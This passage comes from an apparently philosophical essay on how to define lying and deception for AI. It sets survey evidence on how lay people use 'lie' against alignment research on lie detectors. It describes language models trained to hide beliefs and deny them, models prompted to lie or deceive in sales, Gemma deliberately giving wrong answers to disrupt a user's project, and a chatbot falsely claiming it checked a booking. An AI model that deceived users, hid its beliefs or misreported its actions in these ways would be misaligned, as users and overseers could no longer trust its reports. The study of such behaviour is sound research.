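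Turri and Turri, in *The Truth about Lying* (2015), make a similar comparison with physics. Untrained people are often wrong about how objects move, so no theory of motion should depend on their opinions, but it is unclear whether lying could have a hidden nature that people are wrong about in the same way. Turri and Turri also point out that a defective conception of lying leads people to judge speakers unfairly and misdirects research on lie detection. If a lie has to be false, for example, a brain scan might one day show that a suspect believes his associate is in Paris, but it could not show whether he lied about her whereabouts, because that would also depend on where she was.

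The argument from communication is much stronger for common cases than for strange ones. Two people who disagreed about the homeowner could talk for decades without noticing. Counterexamples to a definition are often strange, because a definition that failed on everyday lies would have been rejected quickly. So the argument gives lay judgments the least support in many of the cases where philosophers most want help. A robot that misleads a hotel guest was a strange case in 2021. Chatbots that invent references have since become familiar, so people may now have a more settled way of talking about them.

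### What a survey has to vary

Arico and Fallis recruited 216 undergraduates from an introductory philosophy course that had not covered lying. Each student read four stories and rated from 1 to 7 whether the speaker had lied. One story contained an ordinary lie and another a true statement. A third contained a bald-faced lie. In one such story, Susan tells Aunt Jane that Peter stayed home on Friday, while Aunt Jane is holding Peter's ticket stub from Friday's baseball game. The fourth contained a false statement with a disclaimer. For example, Maria tells her boyfriend that she didn't go running without him, but admits that she wouldn't tell him if she had.

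Ordinary and bald-faced lies both averaged about 6.9, and false statements with disclaimers averaged 6.3. Arico and Fallis conclude that lying does not require an intention to deceive. They think the results best fit a definition Fallis had already proposed, so he had a theory to defend, though the students did not. On that definition, people lie when they say something they believe is false while believing that a norm against doing so is in force.

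The experiment doesn't support the conclusion about intent as well as these ratings suggest, because nobody asked the students whether Susan was trying to deceive her aunt. Arico and Fallis thought it highly unlikely that almost all the students believed she was. But when Rutschmann and Wiegmann later asked about bald-faced lies, participants widely attributed an intention to deceive to the speakers.

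The stories also never separated falsity from belief. Every statement that the students rated as a lie was false, and the speaker knew it. Arico and Fallis acknowledge that their results are therefore consistent with people calling every false statement a lie. They reject this explanation because honest mistakes and slips of the tongue are not lies, and they cite earlier studies in which adults distinguished lies from mistakes. But their own experiment could not rule it out, because a survey can test whether lying requires something only if at least one story lacks it.

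### Blame and expertise

People may also say "he lied" because they disapprove of him. A second experiment by Arico and Fallis gives some reason to worry about this. Their students read about a senator who tells an interviewer something false about his opponent, for instance that the opponent wants to invade Spain to fight terrorism. In one version, the senator knows he is on a comedy show and is playing a caricature of himself. Participants still gave him an average of 4.5 out of 7, slightly towards "lied". Arico and Fallis suggest that people may assume all politicians are liars, or may not have found the joke funny enough to recognise it as one.

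Other results from the same experiment make it unlikely that "lied" was only a term of abuse. When the senator believed he was on the news, his average rating rose to about 6.5, whichever programme he was really on. The students were also no more likely to accuse a senator from the other side of politics of lying than one from their own. If they had used the word mainly to condemn people, they would probably have applied it more often to their opponents.

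Philosophers have practice at separating lying from things that resemble it, and they might say this makes them better judges than students, but they still disagree about Carson's student. With machines, it is also unclear which kind of training should count. A computer scientist may know far more than other people about what goes on inside a chatbot, but that knowledge gives no special insight into the word "lie".

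### Can a true statement be a lie?

How researchers word a question can affect the answers more than whom they ask. The clearest example is the long dispute about whether a lie has to be false.

In one of Coleman and Kay's stories from 1981, Katerina has not studied for an arithmetic test and tells her mother that she is sick, then is surprised to learn that she has measles. About 70% of participants said that she had lied. Turri and Turri at first got a similar result with a story in which federal agents ask Jacob where to find his friend Mary, who has exposed government corruption. He thinks she is at her brother's house, so he says she is at the grocery store, and the agents find her there. Some participants answered yes or no to whether Jacob had lied, and others to whether he had told the truth. Across both groups, 78% answered that he had lied or that he had not told the truth.

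Turri and Turri suspected that the yes-or-no format was responsible. Someone who thinks that lies have to be false might still be reluctant to answer "no", since this could suggest that Jacob was being honest. So in their third experiment they asked 80 new participants to choose whether Jacob set out to lie "and actually did lie" or set out to lie but "only thinks he lied". Jacob was trying to lie in both options, so participants could deny that he succeeded without excusing him. When his statement was false, 36 of 40 people (90%) chose the first option, compared with only 4 of 40 (10%) when it was true. Turri and Turri concluded that lying requires falsity after all.

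Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann, in *Lying despite telling the truth* (2016), replied that participants had probably understood the options differently. People expect the answers they are offered to differ in a sensible way. But if lying only requires saying what one believes false, it makes little sense to say that Jacob tried to lie, said what he meant to say and "only thinks he lied". Participants who understand lying this way have to find some other difference between the options, and the obvious one is whether what Jacob said was false. They may have chosen the second option to report that it was true.

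To test this, Wiegmann and colleagues added the missing information to both answers. Participants could now say that Jacob did lie "although what he said turned out to be true", or that he only thinks he lied "because what he said turned out to be true", and 81% said that he had lied. The researchers also tried a similar format on an undisputed case, in which Jacob makes a promise, tries to keep it and fails. Asked whether he had succeeded or failed in making a promise, most participants said that he had failed, although he had plainly made one. This kind of question is a poor way to settle difficult cases, since it can produce the wrong answer even in a clear one.

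Turri and Turri, in *Lying, Fast and Slow* (2021), defended their view with five more experiments. Some used a story in which Karen thinks her children swam in a neighbour's pool while he was away, but tells him that they didn't. In one version, her statement turns out to be true. For the experiments with two versions, the table gives the share of answers in which participants called the speaker's statement a lie.

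| How participants answered | False statement | Accidentally true statement |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob "actually did lie" or "only thinks he lied" | 90% | 10% |
| Accepting or rejecting "lied" as fast as possible | 90% | 59% |
| Yes or no, after at least 30 seconds of thought | 94% | 58% |
| Karen "lied" or "didn't lie" | 95% | 67% |
| Karen "thinks she lied" and did, or did not | 95% | 26% |
| Describing the statement in one word of their own | 58% | 20% |

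Nobody had mentioned lying to the participants in the last row, so the answer options cannot explain why so many more of them wrote "lie" when the statement was false. Turri and Turri also reply that participants distinguish, without prompting, between seeming to lie and actually lying. One participant who had to explain her answer wrote that the speaker "believed she was lying, but she was in fact telling the truth".

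These results show that people are more likely to say someone lied when the statement is false. They don't show that people think a lie has to be false, because in the plainer formats a majority still called the true statement a lie. The strongest evidence for that requirement, the 26% for Karen, comes from answer options much like those that had caused problems before. When later researchers asked 266 people who had chosen "thinks she lied but did not actually lie" how that answer should be classified, 58% said it meant that Karen did lie. Among people who had answered a simple yes-or-no question, well over 90% classified their answers consistently.

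The follow-up also tested whether people say "yes" because they are seeing things from Karen's point of view. Researchers told one group to answer from their own perspective, using all the facts in the story. In that group, 73% said that Karen had lied, the same as in a group without the instruction, so the simple question seems to have been better than its critics thought.

### One word, several concepts

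When researchers ask whether a true statement was a lie, about 30% of people say it wasn't, and it is unclear how to interpret their answers. A single genuine example of a true lie would show that lies needn't be false. But 70% agreement can't establish that an example is genuine if the other 30% are equally competent speakers.

Turri and Turri now think the best explanation may be that "lie" works like "bird". Flight is central to people's idea of a bird, but they also count penguins as birds. Similarly, a typical lie would be false, but not every lie would have to be. People could then disagree about whether a true statement was a lie, because it would be an untypical case, and neither side would be misusing the word. Arico and Fallis accept that "lie" may be a concept of this kind, but they still think it is worth looking for the definition closest to ordinary usage, because it would show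 which features matter most.

Alternatively, English may have two senses of "lie", only one of which requires falsity. Turri and Turri admit that this explanation is hard to distinguish from the first. We cannot tell which is right from published percentages for a single story, but giving the same people several stories about accidentally true statements could help. If the dissenters are using the narrower sense, most of them should dissent every time, whereas if they are unsure how to treat an untypical case, their answers should vary with the details.

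Both explanations are a problem for step 5, which assumes that competent use reveals one fixed set of requirements. If "lie" has two senses, some uses of it for machines could be literal and correct without being evidence about the sense that requires a belief. If "lie" works like "bird", a mindless machine's falsehood could count as an untypical lie, but calling belief "inessential" would be misleading, because people might accept a lie without belief only when it closely resembles ordinary lies in other ways.

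People's understanding of lying may also differ between languages. Hardin (2010), in *The Spanish notion of Lie*, found that speakers of Ecuadorian Spanish also have a typical lie in mind, but rank its elements differently from English speakers. Peeters (2018), in *(White) lies and (pieux) mensonges*, calls it a myth that all human beings share an intuitive understanding of lying. Even Bislama, an English-based creole of Melanesia, has no strict equivalent of the verb "lie". A survey in English can therefore be excellent evidence about the English word without showing whether speakers of other languages divide up dishonesty in the same way.

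### Can a question be a lie?

Some lay judgments change much less with wording than those about true statements. In *Can a Question Be a Lie?*, Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) asked people about a case in which Harry wants Rosa to think that his friend John is rich. John has no car, but Harry asks her, "Did you know that John owns a Mercedes?" The philosopher Andreas Stokke holds that such a question can be misleading but cannot be a lie, because Harry only presupposes that John owns a Mercedes and doesn't say it.

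Ordinary speakers disagree with him. Viebahn and colleagues tested eight questions of this kind. They asked some participants only whether the speaker had lied, and others also whether the speaker had misled or deceived the listener. If people had been saying "lied" only because they lacked a better word, the extra questions should have made them less willing to say it. The share who said Harry lied in asking his question was 97% without the extra questions and 94% with them. Across all eight stories, the share ranged from 85% to 97% without them and from 72% to 97% with them. None of the eight differences was statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

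In a second experiment, the extra questions did change people's answers, which is evidence against the objection that they were too weak a test because participants could answer yes to all three. In this experiment, Brian is selling a car that has begun to overheat. When a buyer asks about overheating, he says that he drove the car across the Mojave desert on a very hot day last year and had no problems. That is true, but he says it to hide the fault. When people could say only whether he had lied, 69% said yes. When they could also say that he had misled and deceived the buyer, this fell to 45%. Among the same participants, the extra questions made almost no difference to judgments about Harry, whom about 90% called a liar either way.

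The comparison with Brian makes the result about Harry convincing. It shows that some people use "lied" in place of "misled" when they have no other way to criticise a speaker, and that the extra questions can reveal this. It also suggests that lay people can tell lying from misleading well enough to disagree with an expert about which of the two a particular case is.

Viebahn and colleagues also varied the form of the sentence. People said that Harry lied when he exclaimed, "What a nice Mercedes John owns!" and when he told Rosa to keep in mind that John owned one. They were slightly more confident when he simply stated it, averaging 6.9 out of 7, compared with 6.4 when he asked a question. A question may be a less typical lie than a statement, but hardly anyone doubted that Harry's question was a lie.

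### How strong is the evidence about machines?

The judgments about questions are strong evidence because nearly everyone made them, they were consistent across several stories, and people still made them when they could criticise the speaker in other ways. The same participants also gave sensible answers in clear cases. By these standards, Kneer's finding that 92% of people said a robot had lied is promising but has had little testing.

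The majority is as large as the one for Harry. If people judge the robot as they judge a human, changing the wording would probably not reduce it much. In the experiments on human lying, 90% to 95% of participants said that a speaker who made a false statement had lied, whichever set of answers they had to choose from. The robot's 64% for an accidentally true statement is less certain. The later experiment on Karen gives some support to the yes-or-no question that produced this figure, but nobody has repeated that experiment with a robot.

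Nobody has offered people a better word than "lied" for what the robot did. "Misled" and "deceived" would not be enough, since people may hesitate to apply them to a machine for the same reasons. A researcher could ask half of the participants only whether Ken lied, and ask the other half also whether he gave false information and whether he malfunctioned. If the extra questions made people less likely to say that the robot lied, but no less likely to say that the human lied, some people had probably been using "lied" in a weaker sense for the robot.

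Relying on one story is a bigger problem. Viebahn and colleagues found large differences even between very similar cases. When participants could also answer that the speaker had misled or deceived someone, 97% said that a man with no children had lied when he asked a stranger for money for his "ill son". Only 72% said so of a woman who asked a colleague whether he had seen John's new baby yet, calling the boy "her". If small details can change judgments this much for human speakers, they could well matter as much for machines.

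Kneer's experiment also had no case in which the robot clearly was not lying. Viebahn and colleagues included such a case with a human speaker, Zach, who truthfully tells a colleague when a meeting will take place. Between 4% and 13% of participants still said he had lied, depending on the experiment and the number of questions. Some of them must have been careless or confused, although they had all passed an attention check.

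That matters for step 2 because between 8% and 15% of the people who read about the robot's false statement said that the robot lied but denied that it intended to deceive. This group is about as large as the group who said that Zach lied, so carelessness alone might account for much of it. Kneer's stricter exclusions probably removed more careless participants, but his experiment had no case like Zach's, so we can't tell how many remained.

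It is also uncertain how far people's competence with "lie" extends to machines, because they learned the word from cases of humans lying. When they apply it to a robot, they may be following a rule that already covers robots or deciding a question the rule left open. Strong agreement among people who have never discussed the subject would usually suggest that they share a rule. But the hotel story gives the robot a belief, so even a rule that requires belief could produce the same agreement.

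## How do alignment researchers define lying, and do ordinary judgments play a part?

Researchers who test lie detectors for language models must first decide what counts as a lie, because each test example needs a label. One test set in *Did you lie?* contains about 5,000 examples. Some research teams define lying, while others define deception, which includes misleading people without saying anything false. The teams disagree about whether the system has to believe its statement is false and whether it has to be trying to mislead anyone.

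### Saying what the model believes false

*Did you lie?*, by three researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, instructs an AI judge to count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, without requiring an intent to deceive. By that definition Sartre's prisoner lied, because he believed his statement was false, even though it turned out to be true. The paper's main text also requires the statement to be false, so by its definition he did not lie. This difference probably has little effect on the results, because the 5,000 examples use trivia questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so the answers it believes are false really are false.

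The researchers have a practical reason for counting a statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false. Suppose engineers fine-tune a model to say that the sky is green. The model may come to believe this, or it may say it as a reflex, without internally representing it as false. In either case, a detector that reports no lie has not failed. The researchers hope that detectors will one day support claims such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has a hidden goal". Nobody could trust a detector to support such claims if its developers had tested it on models that believed what they were saying.

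It takes a lot of work to show that a model has the required belief. The researchers trained 13 models to hide something, and some learned to treat the user as a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. When a user asked one of them to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "je suis allée", the form a woman would use. When the user asked directly, it said it had no information about their gender. On new questions where gender was relevant, the models trained from the newer of the researchers' two base models assumed the learned gender in 78% of cases. An earlier model, which another team had trained to treat its user as male, did so in 49%.

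Detectors did much worse on these models than on models that were simply told to lie. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed, so guessing would score 0.5. Median scores for the three detectors that use a model's internal activity or answer probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

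They also acknowledge a circularity. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must first find out what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection, so they may end up testing detectors only on lies that are relatively easy to detect.

### Answering wrongly when told to lie

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, describe lying as knowingly producing falsehoods to achieve some further objective. This description includes both a belief and an aim, but their measure of lying uses neither directly. They start from P(truth), the probability that a model gives a correct answer, and define two quantities:

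P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

The bar means "given", and the lying intent comes from the prompt. The intent can be explicit, as in "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?", or implicit, as in a prompt to act as a salesperson and do whatever it takes to sell a product. If a model normally answers 96% of questions correctly but only 8% when prompted to lie, its P(hallucination) is 4% and its P(lying) is 92%.

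This measure counts an honest mistake as a lie if the model makes it under a lying prompt. Huan and colleagues limit the problem by using questions that the model normally answers correctly. In one experiment, the model rarely got the questions wrong normally but almost always answered falsely when told to lie. When they disabled 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, which pass information between parts of a text, the rate of lying fell to about the normal rate of hallucination.

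The opposite error would matter more to someone worried about dishonest models. If a model lied without being told to, the formula would count its false answer as a hallucination. That is acceptable in a study of how models carry out an instruction to lie, but it would be a serious fault in a test for models that lie unprompted.

A model that obeys "Tell a lie" also may not be lying in the ordinary sense. If it answers "Sydney", it gives the user the falsehood they asked for. By the standard definition, that answer is a lie only if the model wants the user to believe it. The salesperson prompt avoids this problem, because the customer hasn't asked for false information.

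### Deceiving in order to achieve something

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. This definition excludes both mistakes and statements that a model knows to be false but makes without intending to deceive.

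They include intent in the definition because they want a detector to catch models that are trying to mislead their developers. Developers can measure a habit such as flattery with ordinary tests and train the model out of it. But a deceptive model might behave well during those tests, so developers would need another way to discover what it was doing.

Smith and colleagues compare AI systems with animals, and count deception as strategic only when the deceiver acts because of what it expects its target to think, as a poker player does when she bluffs. A stick insect whose shape fools predators is not deceiving strategically. Neither is an opossum that plays dead when it feels threatened, or a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet only because whining has got it into the garden before. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the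 opossum than the poker player.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) also requires both belief and intent. It adapts a psychological definition of human deception by removing the parts that apply only to humans, such as nonverbal behaviour. The resulting definition describes deception as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. The belief and intent requirements were both already in the human definition.

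#### Why beliefs are hard to attribute

Smith and colleagues take an interpretationist view of belief, which relies on predicting what a system does. If we know what an agent wants and see how it acts, we can often work out what it believes. This works fairly well for animals, since we can usually guess that they want food, safety or a mate. It is harder for language models because nobody is sure what they want, if anything, so several combinations of beliefs and goals may explain the same answer equally well. A chatbot that only talks also gives us no separate actions to compare with its words.

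Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they had great difficulty getting it to stop claiming to be Qwen. They think the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, its false claim was sincere.

In another test, Gemini received a prompt in which it was a secret service agent guarding classified documents and the president asked whether there had been a breach. Its reply began "I snap to attention" and went on to describe the agent's voice and posture. The benchmark that supplied the scenario would label this reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues suspect that Gemini was writing fiction.

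Some alignment researchers consider dropping the requirement of intent and looking only for statements that a model knows to be false. Such statements should be easier to produce in experiments than strategic deception, because they include more kinds of behaviour. But researchers would still have to establish what the model believed, and role-play would still make the results hard to interpret.

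One of their examples shows how a known falsehood can differ from an attempt to deceive. A user asked Gemma, another Google model, a multiple-choice question and said the correct answer would help with a dangerous project. The prompt told Gemma to reply with a single letter, but Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then told the user it was deliberately trying to disrupt the project. If Gemma knew the right answer, *Did you lie?* would count the wrong letter as a lie, but Gemma could hardly have been trying to deceive the user, because it immediately explained what it had done.

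### Defining deception by its effects

Other researchers avoid these difficulties by focusing less on the system and more on how it affects the people it talks to. In 2021, *Truthful AI* proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that contemporary systems should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. A system can violate this standard without knowing that its statement is false. *AI Deception*, a 2023 survey by Park and colleagues, defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than saying what is true. This definition excludes ordinary chatbot confabulations, because in those cases the system has not learned to manipulate anyone. A 2025 survey, *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, takes its definition from signalling theory, which biologists use to study deception in animals.

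Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, counts a statement as deceptive about a question if it tends to move people away from the belief they would endorse with all the relevant information and enough time to think. The system's beliefs and aims play no part in this definition. For example, an advertisement might mention that a car won a safety award but not that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. People usually tolerate this from human advertisers, but if an AI system wrote the advertisement, Tarsney's standard could count it as deceptive even though every sentence in it was true.

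His reason is partly that people disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions, and that particular ones would be hard to identify even if people agreed. But he gives more weight to the harm. He says a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". He also wants AI to meet stricter standards than people do, and says we should be willing to cover behaviour we would not ordinarily call deceptive in humans.

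Tarsney compares people's beliefs with what they would endorse on reflection, not with the truth or the evidence. Otherwise, a system could hide vaccines' side effects from someone who might overreact to them, leave that person with the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, and still count as honest.

Dung (2025) argues in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* that a system capable of deception must at least be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Dung uses "goal" in an undemanding sense, so a system has a goal if attributing it helps explain and predict what the system does. Systems that meet this minimal condition can differ in skill, learning, inclination to deceive, awareness of their situation, and how explicitly they represent what they are doing.

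Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, treat deception as manipulating someone by inducing false beliefs. They reserve "strategic deception" for systems that can tell the truth but selectively mislead when they have an incentive or instruction to. Their general definition is broader than ordinary definitions of human deception, which typically require intent, and they list this as a shortcoming.

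#### What auditors can see

*ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing generative AI, gives the most straightforward reason for dropping intent from the definition of deception: "intent is not identified from the transcript". Its auditors have only a transcript and supporting material, such as documents and records of the tools the system used. They therefore count as deception any material claim that conflicts with this evidence or goes beyond it. For example, a travel chatbot might tell a customer that it has checked a booking when the records show that it never opened the booking system. The auditors can establish this without knowing why it happened.

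A definition can keep something like a belief clause without referring to human mental states. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) counts an algorithm as deceptive if it causes someone to accept a falsehood, meaning to act as though it were true, and does not itself operate as though it were true. The imaginary airline chatbot that tells passengers their tickets are non-refundable while setting money aside for refunds would meet this definition, but it would not if it also did its accounts on the assumption that no refunds were due.

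Williams and colleagues oppose the "tempting move" of weakening the definitions of lying and deception so that systems can meet them without human psychology. They argue that this defeats the purpose of trying to detect deception inside a model. If deception meant only misleading users, two equally deceptive models could have nothing relevant in common internally, and researchers would learn more by studying the users. Williams and colleagues suggest looking instead for states in the model that work like beliefs and intentions.

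### The seahorse emoji

Thormann argues in a 2026 draft, *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, that definitions of deception based on behaviour conflict with what people would say before they had any theory of it. His main example is a language model that is wrong about an emoji.

Suppose there is no seahorse emoji, but people on several internet forums say there is one. A model trained on those forums represents the claim as true, just as it does the claim that Paris is the capital of France. When a user asks whether the emoji exists, the model answers yes and links to one of the forums, and the user believes it.

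Tarsney's definition makes this answer deceptive, because it moves the user away from the belief she would hold with better information. Thormann argues that the case also fits Dung's minimal condition if the model's goal is to please users, and convincing them with sources helps it do that. Yet the model has only passed on its own mistake. Thormann allows that this may be deceptive in some minimal sense, but it does not seem to him like strategic deception.

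He gives a similar example with people. Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she tells John that it is Tuesday and that they are late for a seminar. John laughs at her for not knowing the days of the week. She hates being belittled, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe her. Mary has given John a false belief that serves her goal of not being laughed at, but she was mistaken and did not deceive him.

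Thormann points out that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements and Dung a minimal capacity, and that neither was trying to define strategic deception. Dung also agrees that in systems with beliefs, those beliefs matter more to deception than whether the behaviour serves a goal. The seahorse example is therefore a reason not to use either account as a complete definition of deception, but it does not show that they fail at their intended purposes.

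#### Beliefs that a thermostat could have

Thormann wants a definition that excludes honest errors without requiring a human mind. He proposes generalised beliefs and desires, or g-beliefs and g-desires. Together, these states produce behaviour that would bring about what the system g-desires if its g-beliefs were true. They must also be able to vary separately, so that changing either would change the behaviour. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating when it measures 17. It behaves differently if either the setting or the temperature changes, so Thormann accepts that it has very limited g-beliefs and g-desires. A table has none because its behaviour cannot vary in this way.

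On his definition, a system strategically deceives someone if three things are true:

1. Its behaviour gives that person a false belief or prevents them from acquiring a true one.
2. It g-believes the truth about the matter.
3. It behaves this way because it g-desires this effect on the person's belief and g-believes that the behaviour will produce it.

A thermostat cannot meet the third condition, because it has no states that represent what anyone thinks. Thormann reports evidence that language models represent the beliefs of characters in stories, but he thinks it is still unclear whether they represent how their own answers affect readers. He suggests looking for such a representation as a model finishes a deceptive answer, then interfering with that representation to see whether the model becomes worse at deceiving.

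#### How much depends on the intuition?

The seahorse and Mary examples are good reasons to require something like a belief, but they do not show that deception also requires an aim. The definition in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* does not mention g-desires, yet it also excludes the seahorse answer, provided that the model consistently operates as though the emoji exists. Thormann therefore needs other examples to support his third condition, and he uses reflexes such as the opossum's.

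He also gives arguments that do not depend on his intuitions. A system that represents what its listeners believe can adapt its deception to each of them, which makes it more dangerous than one that misleads people by reflex. Engineers can also use his definition to decide what to look for inside a model. Finally, the definition fits how researchers already contrast strategic deception with hallucination, a usage that Thormann (2026) calls "more than loose talk" in the slides for a talk.

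Thormann's claim about pre-theoretic intuitions rests on his own judgment of the examples, not on a survey. Many people would probably agree with him about lying. The robotics engineer who said that ChatGPT hadn't lied to him, and attributed its errors to incompetence, drew much the same distinction. But people may use "deceptive" more loosely than "lie", as when they call packaging deceptive without considering anyone's intentions.

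### Three answers about the same emoji

The definitions are easier to compare when the false statement stays the same. In each of these cases, a model falsely tells a user that there is a seahorse emoji, and the user believes it.

- **The honest error.** The model represents the claim as true, as in Thormann's example.
- **The reflex.** The model represents the claim as false. The user says that she is sure the emoji exists, and the model agrees because its training has rewarded agreement. It isn't trying to make her believe anything.
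- **The sale.** The model represents the claim as false. Its prompt tells it to sell an emoji keyboard at any cost, and it says that the keyboard includes the official seahorse emoji so that the customer will believe this and buy it.

| Definition | What it defines | Honest error | Reflex | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Did you lie?* | Lying | No | Yes | Yes |
| Huan and colleagues | Lying | No | No | Yes |
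| Tarsney | Deception | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smith and colleagues | Strategic deception | No | No | Yes |

Thormann's definition would give the same answers as the definition in the last row. The answers in the row for Huan and colleagues come from their formula, which classifies the reflex as a hallucination because nothing in the prompt called for a lie.

In the middle case, the results depend on why the model doesn't aim to mislead. Suppose the user is writing a quiz and asks for a false fact about emoji. The model's answer would now count as a lie under the formula used by Huan and colleagues, because the prompt called for a falsehood. It would no longer be deceptive by Tarsney's standard, because the user would know not to believe it. The results under the other two definitions would not change.

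Tarsney can count the honest error as deception without contradicting *Did you lie?*, which does not count it as a lie, because one defines deception and the other defines lying. The real disagreements are between definitions of the same concept. On lying, Huan and colleagues disagree with *Did you lie?* about whether the reflex is a lie. On deception, Tarsney disagrees with Smith and colleagues about whether either the error or the reflex is the kind that matters.

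### The hotel robot is like the seller

Kneer's robot says something it thinks is false, and about 85% of participants said it intended to deceive the guest. For most participants, then, its statement is like the sale, the one case that all four definitions count. People who called the robot a liar gave the answer expected under both definitions of lying, and nearly all of them also said that it had deceived the guest. The two definitions give different results for the error and the reflex, but Kneer tested neither, so the 92% cannot help anyone choose between the definitions.

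Some of the definitions give different results for the version in which the manager really has gone out, but only because they disagree about whether a lie has to be false. In that version, 64% of participants said the robot had lied, while about 18% said it had actually deceived the guest. The judge in *Did you lie?* would also count the robot's statement as a lie. The definition in that paper's main text would not, because it requires a false statement. Neither would the formula used by Huan and colleagues, which counts only wrong answers. Tarsney's standard fits the low figure for deception, since the guest ends up with the belief she would endorse if she knew everything.

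These answers give some support to the judge's instructions over the main text, if ordinary judgments should count here at all. They are not evidence for or against the belief clause or the intent clause, because the two endings differ only in where the manager is.

### Why did researchers drop the intent clause?

No team appears to have dropped the intent clause because of what ordinary people say about machines. *ASSERT* dropped it because auditors cannot measure intent from a transcript. Tarsney dropped it partly because mental states are hard to establish, but mainly because he cares about the effects on people.

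Ease of measurement only partly explains why *Did you lie?* leaves intent to deceive out of its definition, because the belief clause it keeps is very hard to verify. Its researchers want to know whether a model's statements match its beliefs, which doesn't require knowing its motive. In a footnote, they say that their definition is broader than colloquial usage, which typically also requires an intent to deceive. They support this with the Oxford English Dictionary and an earlier AI paper, not with a survey.

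Rutschmann and Wiegmann found that people count indifferent lies as lies while denying that the speaker intended to deceive anyone. If most English speakers use the word this way, the definition in *Did you lie?* is closer to ordinary usage than its footnote suggests, at least for human speakers. The paper could have cited this finding as a reason to drop the intent clause.

The researchers do use the ordinary word in one of their detectors, where they ask the model "did you lie in the last message?" without defining "lie". The model has presumably learned the word from the way people use it. But the researchers train the detector on examples they have already sorted into lies and honest answers, so the model's use of the word doesn't determine what counts as a lie. Changing the question made little difference. The median balanced accuracy was 0.82 when they asked whether the model had lied,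 and 0.79 when they asked whether it had been honest or whether its answer was truthful.

Ordinary usage influences the philosophers more. Dung cites his account's fit with current usage in its favour, but he relies mainly on its usefulness for describing and explaining how systems differ. Thormann relies more heavily on usage, and he uses it to argue for stricter conditions on deception. He appeals to ordinary intuitions to restore a requirement of something like belief, and combines them with researchers' usage to restore a requirement of something like intent. The argument from lay judgments, by contrast, is supposed to show that a machine can lie without believing or intending anything.

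## Must a technical definition match ordinary use?

Step 6 of the argument is that a definition of AI lying should match the folk concept of lying. Scientists often reject such demands. People used to count whales as fish, and biologists reclassified them because a category of fish without whales was more useful for research. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used this example in 1950 to show how far a scientific concept may depart from the everyday concept it replaces. He allowed "considerable differences" between the two when they served the purpose, according to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap.

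### Carnap's four criteria

Carnap called this kind of replacement explication. He wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, but more exact, and also fruitful and simple, and he treated all four as matters of degree. *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) describes Carnap's example of warmth and temperature. People judge by touch which of two plates is warmer, while physicists measure temperature with thermometers. The plate that feels warmer usually has the higher temperature, so the concepts are similar. Temperature is also more exact, it is fruitful because it appears in laws such as the ideal gas law, and the rules for using it are simple.

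Suppose researchers define AI lying as a system stating something it believes is false. This definition keeps the belief clause and drops the intent clause, much as *Did you lie?* does.

Carnap's test of similarity is whether people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. The definition passes for everyday lies, and it covers the shop assistant who doesn't care whether his customer believes him. But it also counts novelists as liars. The standard definition excluded fiction by requiring an intent to deceive. Without that requirement, a chatbot lies whenever it supplies a false fact that a user requested for a quiz. Researchers could fix this by counting only statements that the hearer may reasonably take as sincere. Fallis's definition has a similar condition, though it requires the speaker to believe that a norm against saying false things is in force. For a machine,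 it might be enough that the norm is in force.

Dropping intent removes one unclear term from the definition, but the gain in exactness is smaller than it looks because "believes" remains, and nobody has a reliable way to measure what a language model believes. Researchers could make the term exact by stipulating, for example, that whatever a model answers under neutral prompts is its belief. That rule would fail for a model that had learned to hide its beliefs, because it would probably hide them under neutral prompts too.

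A concept is fruitful, in Carnap's sense, if it helps people formulate general laws or theorems. For lying, one such law might be that models show the same internal trace whenever they say something they believe is false, whatever the topic. The results so far are discouraging, since detectors that worked on models told to lie did much worse on models trained to hide something. The definition may group different things together, or the detectors may just be poor.

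The definition does best on simplicity, since it has one mental condition instead of the standard definition's two. But Carnap gave simplicity the least weight and used it to choose between concepts that had already met the other three criteria.

None of this requires the definition to agree with a survey, but surveys can help with an earlier step. Carnap wanted people to clarify, before defining a term, which uses of the old word they meant to replace. The logician Alfred Tarski, for example, gave an exact account of "true" as it applies to sentences, but did not try to cover its use in "true friend". Someone defining AI lying has to decide whether to cover misleading questions, accidentally true statements and falsehoods told to be kind. Experiments on ordinary speakers are a good way to discover such cases and to learn that people disagree about some of them.

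#### More than one definition

Carnap also allowed several explications of the same concept, and he had reason to, because he once confused two of his own. Scientists say that evidence E "confirms" a hypothesis H, and they may mean either of two things:

- H is probable given E: P(H | E) is above some threshold.
- E makes H more probable than it was: P(H | E) > P(H).

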